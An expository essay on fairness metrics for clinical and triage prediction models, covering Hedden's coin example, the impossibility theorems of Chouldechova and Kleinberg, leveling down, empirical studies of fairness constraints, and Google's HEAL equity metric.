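Even a model with good data and the right label can make more errors for one group than for another. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that this need not be unfair. In his example, everyone in a population receives a weighted coin at random, marked with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes, again at random, into room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coins will land heads.

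The best method is to read each label, use it as that person's risk score, and predict heads whenever it is above 0.5. This method takes no account of the room, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of the room they are in. Now suppose that each room holds 20 people:

- In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75, and 8 have coins labelled 0.125.
- In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6, and 10 have coins labelled 0.4.

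If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, room A has nine heads from the first kind of coin and one from the second. Room B has six and four. Half the people in each room get heads, yet the method does much better in room A:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that the method missed | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails that the method called heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that came true | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
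| All errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The method fails equalized odds because the coins in room B are closer to even, so their flips are harder to predict. Hedden tests 11 statistical criteria, and the method meets only calibration within groups, since a label of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance of heads in either room. Because a perfectly fair method can fail the other ten, Hedden concludes that fairness does not require them. A failure may still be evidence that something else is wrong.

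The same could be true of a triage model. Suppose two districts have equally many urgent patients, but those from one district more often arrive with vague symptoms. A model that made the best possible use of every nurse's note would still miss more urgent patients from that district. On Hedden's argument, an auditor should treat the higher miss rate as a reason to look for a fault, not as proof of one.

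Hedden's practical advice comes from an analogy with traffic. Charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour reduces congestion but falls hardest on poorer drivers. The city could exempt them, but that would complicate the scheme. Hedden thinks it would do better to keep the simple charge and cut income tax for everyone on low earnings. Similarly, a hospital could leave an accurate triage model alone and help the poorer district by other means.

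*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) divides a decision system into a predictive model, which estimates how likely something is, and a decision function, which turns the estimate into an action. For example, a bank's model might put an applicant's chance of default at 14.8 percent, and the bank's rule might be to lend to anyone below 30 percent. Predictions are unfair if they contain systematic errors about a group, while decisions are unfair if they violate the right principle for distributing the good in question.

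Beigang imagines a university whose model gives applicants with A or B grades an 80 percent chance of success and everyone else 40 percent. The university admits applicants whose chance is above 70 percent, which lets in two of the four applicants without dyslexia and one of the four with it. Among successful students, the predicted chance was the same in both groups, and the same was true among unsuccessful students, so the predictions satisfy equalized odds. Someone who thinks dyslexia should not affect the chance of a place will still find the admissions unfair. More accurate predictions would not fix this, and the university would have to change its decision rule, perhaps by using a different cut-off for applicants with dyslexia.

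A defender of technical audits can use this distinction to argue for limiting the auditor's job to the predictions. Beigang, however, holds that a system needs both kinds of fairness to be morally acceptable.

The division also works less well for triage. Paulus and Kent contrast the statin decision with *polar* predictions, where patients want a score at one end of the scale. When a hospital rations intensive care beds or donated organs, for example, everybody who could benefit wants to rank high. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness matters here even if the model is unbiased. The same equation can be used for both kinds of prediction. Doctors use estimates of kidney function to choose a drug dose, where the patient wants an accurate estimate, and to set priorities for transplants, where she may want one that moves her up the list.

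Triage is polar, meaning most patients want the same outcome, to see a doctor sooner. Beigang responds to the worry that predictions and decisions are hard to separate by arguing that people can usually tell when a system is estimating a probability and when it is allocating a good. That is true of a bank's risk score, but a language model that processes a nurse's note and outputs "level 3" does both at once, so the auditor has no separate probability to test. It may also be that nobody has decided how many false alarms to accept in order to catch one more urgent case. A hospital could partly restore the distinction by asking the model for a probability and setting the cut-off itself.

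The coins differ from patients in other ways. Hedden acknowledges that being in room B carries no history of oppression and has no effect on anybody's coin. According to a reply to Hedden summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, fairness does not always require the rejected criteria, but some widely used systems may need to meet them. The coins are also always labeled correctly, whereas the accuracy of a hospital triage note depends on the conversation behind it, and symptoms may look vague because the patient had no interpreter.

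An auditor who looks only at the software will not find this out. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) thinks computer scientists like fairness metrics partly because the metrics let them set aside the organisation around an algorithm and work on a tidy mathematical problem. Andrew Selbst and colleagues called this the "framing trap" in a 2019 paper on abstraction. For a triage model, the mathematical problem leaves out the interpreter, the queue and the nurse who can overrule the rating.

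In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) makes a similar complaint about "formal algorithmic fairness", which examines one decision in isolation. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores treats like cases alike, but it also passes on the inequalities between the schools they attended. Green instead proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which means evaluating whether an algorithm reduces injustice in practice. He recommends reducing both the disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people whom the decision goes against. In an emergency department, the first might mean paying for interpreters, and the second might mean having a nurse recheck everyone in the waiting room every half hour, so that a patient whom the model missed is delayed by 30 minutes instead of six hours.

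Green does not want to turn this into another formula. Green and Hedden would both often leave the algorithm alone and change something around it, but they disagree about what to call fair. Hedden could call the triage model fair and treat the hospital's use of it as a separate matter. Green would worry that calling the model fair makes an unjust process look acceptable.

Hedden's argument gives auditors a good reason to stop treating unequal error rates as proof of unfairness, but little reason to ignore what a hospital does with the predictions. If a fair algorithm unavoidably harms a disadvantaged group and nobody can fix the harm by other means, Hedden sees good reason to modify the algorithm or stop using it. Small hospitals will often be in this position because they cannot change the tax system and may not be able to afford a new clinic.

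### The auditor's mandate

Suppose the hospital's auditor concludes that the triage model does too little for the poorer district and that the hospital should not use it. Patients from the richer district might reasonably ask who gave a statistician the authority to decide this. Neither district chose the auditor, who probably works for the hospital or the developer. Even people who agree that firms have a duty to reduce disparities disagree about how far that duty extends, so the auditor has no agreed standard to apply.

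Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that fairness metrics have often served as "a back door for values". Data cannot determine how strong a correction should be, but because redistribution is a partisan subject in the United States, it is tempting to present it as a technical repair. Narayanan recalls that in 2017 the researcher Solon Barocas warned that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Some of that resistance now comes from the US government, which favours equal treatment over equal results.

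This objection is serious, but it also applies to technical audits. Selvaraj and colleagues took the nurses' decisions as correct, so their audit cannot detect any unfairness that the software shares with the nurses. They also chose five percentage points as the smallest difference that matters. If an insurer handled 50,000 requests a year from each of two groups, and the software's error rate were four percentage points higher for one group, that group would suffer 2,000 more errors a year, yet the audit would report no meaningful disparity. These choices may be sensible, and Selvaraj and colleagues state them openly, but the choices are still judgments about how much unequal error patients should accept, and statisticians have no special authority over that either.

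Paulus and Kent accept that choosing between fairness criteria involves a value judgment, and they want patients, clinicians, developers, insurers and experts in ethics and law to have a say in it. An auditor who applies a default metric makes that judgment without them. If the auditor writes "no bias found" because the triage model's error rates are equal, they are in effect telling the hospital that it is acceptable to miss 20 urgent patients from one district and 10 from the other.

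The two-stage view is meant to respect both points by leaving the verdict to an accountable committee. For example, the auditor might report that a lower cut-off for the poorer district would reduce its missed urgent cases from 20 to 12 but raise its false alarms from 160 to 240. The hospital would get ten extra false alarms for each additional urgent patient it found, and some people from both districts would wait longer. The auditor can work out these effects, but the committee would decide whether to accept them.

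This division roughly follows Beigang's distinction, in that the auditor judges the predictions and the committee judges the allocation. It also accommodates Green's wider view, because a committee can decide to pay for interpreters, which an auditor can only recommend.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the auditor still influences the decision by choosing what to report. For example, a committee that receives only the model's error rates won't learn how many patients the nurses missed before the model was in use. The committee therefore has to choose the groups and outcomes before the audit starts, which makes the division between its role and the auditor's less clear.

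A committee can also fail. If the executive who signed the contract also appoints the committee's members, they may approve whatever comes before them. A developer that sells one model to 300 hospitals may face 300 committees, some with nobody who can interpret the results, and a rural clinic may have no committee at all. Drawing on research on algorithmic fairness, the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues that Daniels and Sabin's accountability for reasonableness, the obvious procedure for a committee to follow, needs amendment because of AI's effect on medical decisions.

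A committee's approval also doesn't help a patient who thinks her rating is wrong. Narayanan worries more about the lack of rights to an explanation and an appeal than about the lack of bias audits. In the Netherlands, an automated system used to accuse people of welfare fraud led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. A hospital that adopts the two-stage view would still need a way for patients in the waiting room to ask a nurse to check again.

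With those repairs, the two-stage view seems the best answer to the problem of mandate. The objection shows that auditors should not decide alone how much disparity is too much, but it is no reason to leave the nurses' old figures out of their report.

### Comparable results and convenient excuses

If two hospitals define an urgent case in the same way, a miss rate of 10 percent means the same thing in both, but "advances health equity" has many possible meanings. One auditor might approve a model because it helps the poorest patients, while another might reject the same model because it helps everyone else more. Buyers could then no longer compare products. A developer with an inaccurate model could also claim that its mistakes served a moral goal, and some measures of disparity can also be gamed.

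Narayanan warns that companies selling software for screening job applicants advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but none that Narayanan knows of has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one tool that scores video interviews, digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video made its score much higher.

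A triage model that ignores the nurse's note and flags 30 percent of patients at random satisfies equalized odds, because on average it catches 30 percent of the urgent patients in each district and raises false alarms for 30 percent of the others. No hospital should use such a model. This supports the fear that companies will use fairness to excuse poor products, but it is awkward for the technical-only view, because a purely statistical bias audit can provide that excuse.

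A better protection is to require a minimum level of accuracy for every group before anyone considers equity, so that a model that does not work cannot be approved on moral grounds. Decision-makers can then state their priorities as numerical weights. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) does this for COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, by combining weighted measures of accuracy and fairness. The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, while the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. People who give similar weight to Brier accuracy and equal opportunity will generally rate COMPAS higher than people who care only about logarithmic accuracy. Two people who disagree about the software can therefore find out whether they disagree about its performance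 or about the weights.

The hospital could do the same with two triage models. Suppose Model P misses 20 urgent patients from the poorer district and 10 from the richer one, while Model Q misses 14 and 18, respectively. Model P misses fewer patients overall, 30 against 32. If a missed patient from the poorer district counts *w* times as much as one from the richer district, the weighted harm is 20*w* + 10 for Model P and 14*w* + 18 for Model Q. Model Q has the lower weighted harm when 6*w* is greater than 8, or *w* is greater than about 1.33.

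A committee that chooses Model Q therefore gives a missed patient from the poorer district at least a third more weight. If the committee publishes that figure, doctors and patients can challenge it, and another hospital can redo the calculation with its own weight. They could do neither if the committee said only that Model Q was more equitable.

The demand for comparable results is still reasonable. Auditors should report the ordinary error rates in the same form everywhere, with a weighted score beside them rather than in their place. A stated weight, such as 1.33, can still be arbitrary, but stating it makes clear which number people have to argue about.

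### Patients as individuals

Model Q misses eight more urgent patients from the richer district than Model P does. One of them might be a cleaner who rents a room there and is having a heart attack. It is hard to justify to him that his case counted for less because his neighbours are well off. This objection is more fundamental than the others because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the data and an elected committee had set the weights.

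Hedden similarly doubts whether we owe fairness to groups at all, as opposed to the individuals in them. Paulus and Kent find the same conflict in the principles behind discrimination law. *Anticlassification* is meant to protect individuals from biased decisions, while *antisubordination* is meant to end the lower status of whole groups. They think using race to ration scarce care raises much the same problem as using it to decide who gets a loan. They argue that a lender would be acting unethically if it included race in its model, even if the model became more accurate.

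Leaving race out of a model can also cause harm. For non-polar decisions, Paulus and Kent argue that omitting race when it predicts an outcome makes the estimates worse for all groups, and often worst for minorities, because the model then mostly reflects the majority. Liu and colleagues describe a similar problem with postpartum depression, which doctors have underdiagnosed and undertreated among minority women on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. A model trained on those records underestimates these women's risk of depression. Researchers had to include race and correct for the bias, because removing race would have left the faulty diagnoses in the data.

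Using race to correct an estimate is different from using it to decide who gets the last bed. For allocation decisions, the best reply to the objection is to base the weights on need. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing race, wherever possible, with the factors that cause a difference. For the donated kidneys, that would mean testing for the genetic factors instead of asking whether the donor was Black.

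A triage committee could do something similar. It might find that urgent patients the hospital sends home are more likely to die if they live alone, have no regular doctor or have an untreated chronic disease. It could then treat sending an urgent patient home as a more serious error in those circumstances. More of these patients would come from the poorer district, but the cleaner would get the same extra weight if he lived alone and had no doctor, so he would have no reason to complain that the hospital had judged him by his address.

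Weighting by medical need solves only part of the problem. Hospitals often lack good records of need, particularly for people who have had little care, and may have to estimate it from a patient's neighbourhood. A measure of need can also favour one group so consistently that critics will regard it as a proxy for race. Weighting by need also will not satisfy people who want priority to reflect a lifetime of disadvantage.

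The objection to weights is very strong when a model adds points to a patient's rating because of her race, since two people with the same symptoms then get different treatment. It is weaker when a committee uses weights only to choose between Model P and Model Q, because each patient still faces the same rule as everyone else. Either model will miss somebody, and nobody has a right to the one that would have caught their own case. The cleaner could still object that the hospital chose Model Q because of who would bear its mistakes. The hospital would have a better answer if it could show that the patients Model Q saves were in greater danger than the ones it misses.

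## What the mathematics of fairness metrics settles and leaves open

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot be fair in both senses. The same limit applies to a model that predicts illness when illness rates differ between groups.

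### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this conflict from the confusion matrix. In medical terms, the derivation links four quantities within each group:

- *p*, the prevalence, is the share of patients who are ill.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of ill patients whom the model flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags.
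- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are ill.

A group of *N* patients contains *p* × *N* ill patients, and the model flags TPR × *p* × *N* of them. It also flags some healthy people. If PPV is 0.6, there are four false alarms for every six correct flags, so the number of false alarms is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the false alarms by the number of healthy patients, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

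FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate equals the odds that a patient is ill, times the number of false alarms per correct flag, times the share of ill patients who are flagged. This holds whether a model or a nurse does the flagging, because it follows from how these quantities are defined.

Suppose a model has a TPR of 80 percent and a PPV of 60 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. Thirty percent of patients are ill in group A and 10 percent in group B.

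| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 300 | 100 |
| Healthy | 700 | 900 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 60 | 20 |
| Healthy but flagged | 160 | about 53 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 22.9% | 5.9% |

Two other measures are equal in both groups, but the model fails equalized odds because a healthy person in group A is nearly four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in group B.

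The developer could try to equalize the false positive rates by lowering group A's to 5.9 percent. If the PPV stayed at 60 percent, the model would then catch only 62 of the 300 ill patients in group A, instead of 240. Or the developer could let group B's false positive rate rise to 22.9 percent. With the same TPR, group B would then have about 206 false alarms, and only 28 percent of its flagged patients would be ill.

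The triage model for the hospital with two districts has the opposite pattern. Its true and false positive rates are the same for both districts, so its PPV must differ. About 53 percent of flags are correct for patients from the poorer district, compared with 33 percent for those from the richer one. A nurse who noticed this would have a reason to act faster on flags for patients from the poorer district.

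Under the formula, the conflict disappears only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model produces no false positives. COMPAS met neither condition. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPV and equal TPR, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

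Equal PPV is easy to confuse with calibration. A calibrated score can still have unequal PPV at a given cut-off, because the patients above the cut-off may have higher average scores in one group than in the other, as in Hedden's coin example.

### The same conflict for risk scores

Many clinical models give a probability, and the hospital chooses a cut-off later or leaves the decision to a doctor. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these scores. They started from three conditions, each of which people had proposed as a form of fairness:

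- **Calibration within groups:** predicted risks match observed frequencies in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** ill patients have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** healthy patients have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no flags to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal prevalence.

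The proof is short, and the two groups in the table can illustrate it. If 50 patients have a score of 0.2 and the score is calibrated, ten of them are ill, and their scores also add up to ten. The same is true at every score, so all the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people in it. Let *x* be the average score of healthy patients and *y* the average score of ill patients. Then:

- in group A, 700*x* + 300*y* = 300
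- in group B, 900*x* + 100*y* = 100

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The equation for group A is *y* = 1 − 2.33*x*, and the equation for group B is *y* = 1 − 9*x*. Both hold only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means every healthy patient gets a score of zero and every ill patient a score of one. If the groups had the same prevalence, the two equations would be identical and many values would satisfy them. A model could then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though such scores would be useless to a doctor.

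The proof applies to human judgment as well as software, and to models with or without access to a patient's group. A model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalences are nearly equal. When the prevalences are close, the unavoidable violation may be too small to matter to patients. Developers can also give up one condition, for example by dropping calibration to satisfy equalized odds.

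*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves further impossibility results, which concern the data, the learning algorithm and the class of models a developer may choose from. It also measures unfairness as a ratio between the groups' risks, because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when the risks are low. Suppose a hospital cuts its missed cases from 20 to 6 percent in one district and from 10 to 2 percent in another. The difference shrinks from ten percentage points to four while the ratio grows from two to three, so the hospital could truthfully report that the gap had narrowed or that it had widened.

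### Leveling down

Even when a model can satisfy a fairness metric, it may do so by performing worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients.

Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system catches 60 of the Black patients and 80 of the white ones. The developer can relabel some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those whose low-risk label is least certain. The system now catches 70 of the 100 Black patients who will develop cancer. More healthy people have needless scans, but missing a cancer is far worse, so this seems worthwhile. The developer stops when further relabeling would add too many false alarms.

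The system still catches cancer in ten fewer Black patients than white patients. The developer can equalize the true positive rates by relabelling white patients from high to low risk until the system catches only 70 of them too. The system then misses cancer in ten more white patients than before, and no Black patient is better off.

Standard methods for equalizing true positive rates automatically lower the rate in the group where it was higher, though no developer would set out to do this. The rates only have to be equal, so 70 percent in both groups meets the requirement as well as 80 percent. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it. Relabelling an uncertain case reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to reach parity is to relabel some uncertain cases as positive among Black patients and as negative in the other group. Raising the Black patients'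 rate to 80 percent instead would require changing predictions that were more certain.

When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data, the methods improved the chosen rate for one sex and reduced it for the other. Developers commonly report only the difference between groups, so a reader would see the gap shrink without learning that the rate had worsened for one group.

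The objection to leveling down is that it harms one group without helping the other. That objection doesn't apply to moving a scarce resource from one group to another, because the second group benefits. If a clinic gives its ten spare scans to Black patients instead of white patients, people can argue about whether the Black patients' gain justifies the white patients' loss.

Only *strict egalitarians*, who hold that equality is good in itself and is all that matters in a distribution, can accept leveling down for its own sake. If some residents of a city were getting more public housing than others, strict egalitarians would also have to see abolishing all of it as an improvement. *Pluralist egalitarians* value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that ten additional missed cancers outweigh the smaller gap. People who give priority to the worse off have no reason to want the change,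 since it does not help the worse off. Few philosophers are strict egalitarians, and Mittelstadt and colleagues suspect that most developers who level down have never considered the question.

Someone could still defend leveling down as a means to another end. In Benton County, Oregon, officials suspended all marriage licences while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. A developer might similarly make a model worse for its most profitable customers, so that nobody could sell it until it worked for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such tactics are sometimes justified, but they find little sign that developers think this way. The tactic is also hard to defend in cancer screening, where patients harmed by the worse model may die.

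One proposed alternative is to use *minimum rate constraints*. The developer requires a true positive rate of, say, at least 80 percent in every group, then looks for the most accurate model that achieves it. Making the better-served group worse off does not help meet this requirement. In a test on census data, the method raised the share of women who received a positive decision to match the men's share, without lowering the latter.

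For the same degree of equality, a model that levels up is typically less accurate overall than one that meets in the middle. In screening, leveling up would usually cause more false alarms in the group it is meant to help, and if scanning slots are limited, everyone may wait longer. Someone also has to choose the minimum, which Mittelstadt and colleagues say should depend on how much harm is acceptable in each setting. Setting a minimum doesn't require anyone to narrow the gaps above it. A model that catches 81 percent of cases in one group and 95 percent in the other would pass, even if the group at 81 percent had worse health to begin with.

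### What fairness constraints cost in medical experiments

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) report the largest medical test of these methods in the literature discussed here, in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days, using records from Stanford's hospitals, a Boston intensive care unit and a US insurance database covering more than eight million patients. During training they penalised each model for differences between groups, increasing the penalty step by step. They repeated this for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic.

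With few exceptions, the models performed worse for every group as the penalty for departing from equalized odds or equal true positive rates increased. In one readmission model, the penalty cut a measure of the difference between age groups' predictions from 0.041 to 0.001 but greatly reduced accuracy for every age group. In another, a penalty meant to equalize predictions for readmitted men and women slightly increased the difference.

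In at least one encouraging exception, a penalty for violating demographic parity improved how well the Stanford readmission model ranked Black patients by risk. Its AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.71 initially for white patients. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who is readmitted above a random patient who is not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The improvement is odd because demographic parity is the measure that medical researchers least often want. Pfohl and colleagues also acknowledge that using penalties rather than strict constraints may have exaggerated the trade-offs.

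Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found much the same result for medical images in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, which compared nine training methods on two large collections of chest X-rays. Methods that aimed at equalized odds achieved it when the penalty for violating it was high enough, but only by making the model worse for every group. Methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than simply training the model on equal numbers of images from each group.

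One of their models classified X-rays by whether they showed any disease. It wrongly cleared sick Black patients more often than sick white patients, but it also correctly cleared healthy Black patients more often than healthy white patients. Its AUROC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. An auditor could therefore have reported a serious bias or none, depending on the metric. The labels were also doubtful, because they had been extracted from radiologists' reports by software that earlier evaluations had found surprisingly inaccurate for this task.

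Adjusting a finished model takes less work than retraining it, but it is not reliable either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) enforced equalized odds on trained models in eight domains. On data from a US survey of medical spending, the violation of equalized odds shrank by 12 percent for one type of model and by 30 percent for another. For a third, a random forest, the violation that the method was supposed to reduce grew from 0.053 to 0.071.

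More recent work on emergency care suggests that fairness can require smaller trade-offs. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit, using about 160,000 visits to one and 22,000 to the other. They defined groups by race, ethnicity and gender together, because a model can perform well for women overall and Black patients overall but poorly for Black women. The average share of admitted patients the model missed in these groups fell from 14.2 to 12.5 percent at the larger hospital and from 10.8 to 10.2 percent at the children's hospital.

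The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original at both hospitals. The only visible decline was at the children's hospital, where a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.67 to 0.64, mostly at cut-offs so high that the model flagged few patients.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a 2026 review, nevertheless lists as a principle that trade-offs between fairness and performance are unavoidable. The Boston results show that this claim is too strong, at least for overall accuracy. But they do not contradict the earlier experiments, because Lett and colleagues sought the lowest possible miss rate in the worst-served group while keeping overall accuracy high, rather than parity, partly to avoid leveling down. The gains were modest, and the X-ray methods with a similar aim did no better than balancing the data, so a hospital cannot assume it will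 see the same gains.

None of these experiments tested a language model, and none measured patients' health. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from before the release of ChatGPT. Most reported that they had reduced bias effectively, but none had tested its method in a real clinical setting. Pfohl and colleagues warn that forcing a model to satisfy group fairness "may actively work against" health equity.

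### Does the conflict make the choice a moral one?

Many writers are quick to draw ethical conclusions from the impossibility theorems. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, for example, calls selecting a fairness metric a policy choice, because the trade-offs differ between critical-care triage and screening. That conclusion is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorems alone. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict between metrics.

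The theorems show that a model must violate at least one metric. This is a moral problem only if patients are owed what the violated metric requires. Hedden thinks patients are not owed equal error rates, so he would see no dilemma in the table of two groups. On his view, the model should be calibrated, and the unequal false positive rates result from different rates of illness in the two groups.

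But Hedden reaches this view through a philosophical argument about what fairness requires, and anyone who adopts calibration by default relies on a similar view without defending it. Chouldechova seems right to call fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice of metric is moral at least in the sense that nobody can justify it without saying what patients are owed.

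Facts about how a prediction will be used can still help a great deal in choosing a metric because, as Rajkomar and colleagues pointed out, which errors matter most depends on the use. In Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing, a false positive means a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended. The 160 healthy people flagged in group A have a serious complaint if a flag leads to a biopsy, but they may be glad of it if it leads to a friendly phone call. People who know what a flag leads to may agree on the metric even if they hold different theories of justice.

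Where fairness metrics still conflict, reducing disparities is only one of the moral aims that could guide the choice between them. A hospital could instead try to prevent as much total illness as possible, apply the same cut-off to everyone, or guarantee each group a minimum standard. The theorems are compatible with all of these aims and don't determine which metric to use. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) chooses equal error rates for models that allocate clinical resources because they fit Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which it takes to mean that people with similar medical needs should have a similar chance of being identified. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, cite the same impossibility result but focus on calibration, and say that the choice depends on the clinical use and the type of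 disparity.

How much performance to sacrifice for fairness is also a judgment. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* sorts methods by whether they improve fairness, accuracy, both or neither, and adds a threshold at 90 percent of performance to reflect a preference for performance over fairness. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* gives the two equal importance at the outset and has developers balance them by considering patients' well-being. Two developers could each follow one of these approaches competently and approve different models.

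A commitment to reducing disparities would not settle which of the conflicting metrics to use. Suppose group A is sicker because it is poor. With a true positive rate of 80 percent in both groups, the model misses 60 ill people in group A and 20 in group B. A committee that wanted to narrow the gap might lower the cut-off for group A until the model caught 270 of its 300 ill patients. This would raise group A's true positive rate to 90 percent while group B's stayed at 80. It would also move the false positive rates further apart, so the model would fail equalized odds by a wider margin. The committee might be right to do this, but it could not use any of the parity metrics to defend the decision.

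The theorems also take prevalence as given, though it may be a product of unequal care. In the records of the larger Boston hospital, 39 percent of white patients' emergency visits ended in admission, compared with 14 percent of Black patients' visits. Lett and colleagues had to treat those admission decisions as the correct answers. Perhaps the Black patients were less ill on average, or came with minor problems because they had no regular doctor. But if the hospital sent home some who should have been admitted, a model could satisfy calibration or equalized odds on these records and still repeat those errors with similar patients.

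## Measures that count existing health disparities

Few fairness measures take into account which group was in worse health before the model was introduced. An auditor can calculate equalized odds or calibration, for example, without this information. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications, of which only 19 were developed for health care. Only one, subgroup net benefit, estimates whether decisions based on a model do patients more good than harm.

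Matos and colleagues have reservations about several popular metrics. They advise against equalized odds because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one measure, and they prefer to see the rates side by side. They also doubt that parity is the right goal and suggest asking whether a model is good enough for every group, given what is known about disparities. Few of the metrics come with confidence intervals, even though minority groups in medical datasets are often small.

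Many developers never choose a fairness metric. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) found that none of 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19 had evaluated one.

### HEAL

Google researchers developed HEAL, short for Health Equity Assessment of machine Learning performance, to estimate how likely it is that a model performs better for groups with worse health. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe four steps:

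1. Choose the groups that may face inequity and a measure of the model's performance.
2. Find out how each group's health compares for the conditions that the model deals with.
3. Measure the model's performance in each group.
4. Estimate how likely it is that performance is better where health is worse.

*Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)* (Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a model that uses three photographs of a skin problem and a short medical history to rank the most likely of 288 conditions. The researchers tested the model on 5,420 cases from US primary care and Australian skin cancer clinics. They counted it as right if its top three suggestions included the diagnosis reached by a panel of three dermatologists. To compare men with women and the old with the young, they measured health in years lost to early death plus years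 lived with disability. To compare racial and ethnic groups, they counted only years lost to early death.

The last step uses a rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The researchers set its sign so that a positive value means better performance for groups in worse health. They then drew many random samples from their own cases and calculated the correlation in each. The HEAL metric is the share of samples in which the correlation was positive.

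The result was 80.5 percent for race and ethnicity and 92.1 percent for sex. The result for age was 0.0 percent across all conditions but 73.8 percent for skin cancer alone. The shortfall was in the other conditions, for which people over 70 had the worst health but the model did not perform best for them.

When there are only two groups, such as men and women, the metric is the share of samples in which the model did better for the group in worse health. A score of 80.5 percent does not mean that the model treats 80.5 percent of patients fairly, and it does not show how large any advantage is. A model that is right 85.2 percent of the time for the group in worse health and 85.0 percent for the other could score close to 100 percent if the test set were large enough. A model that was equally accurate for both would score about 50 percent.

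Whether the result for age reveals a disparity is also debatable, because Braveman's definition does not count the poorer health of old people as one. HEAL ranks groups by their health, so somebody has to decide beforehand which groups are disadvantaged. The choice of health measure also matters, because eczema can make people miserable for decades but adds little to a count of years lost to early death.

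A more serious problem is that a developer can raise the score by making the model worse. In an example from Schaekermann and Horn, group A has worse health than group B, and a hospital can choose between two models:

| | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 80% |

Model 1 has the higher HEAL score because it is more accurate for group A, which is in worse health, than for group B. But both models are equally accurate for group A, and Model 1 is ten percentage points less accurate than the other model for group B, so choosing it would be leveling down.

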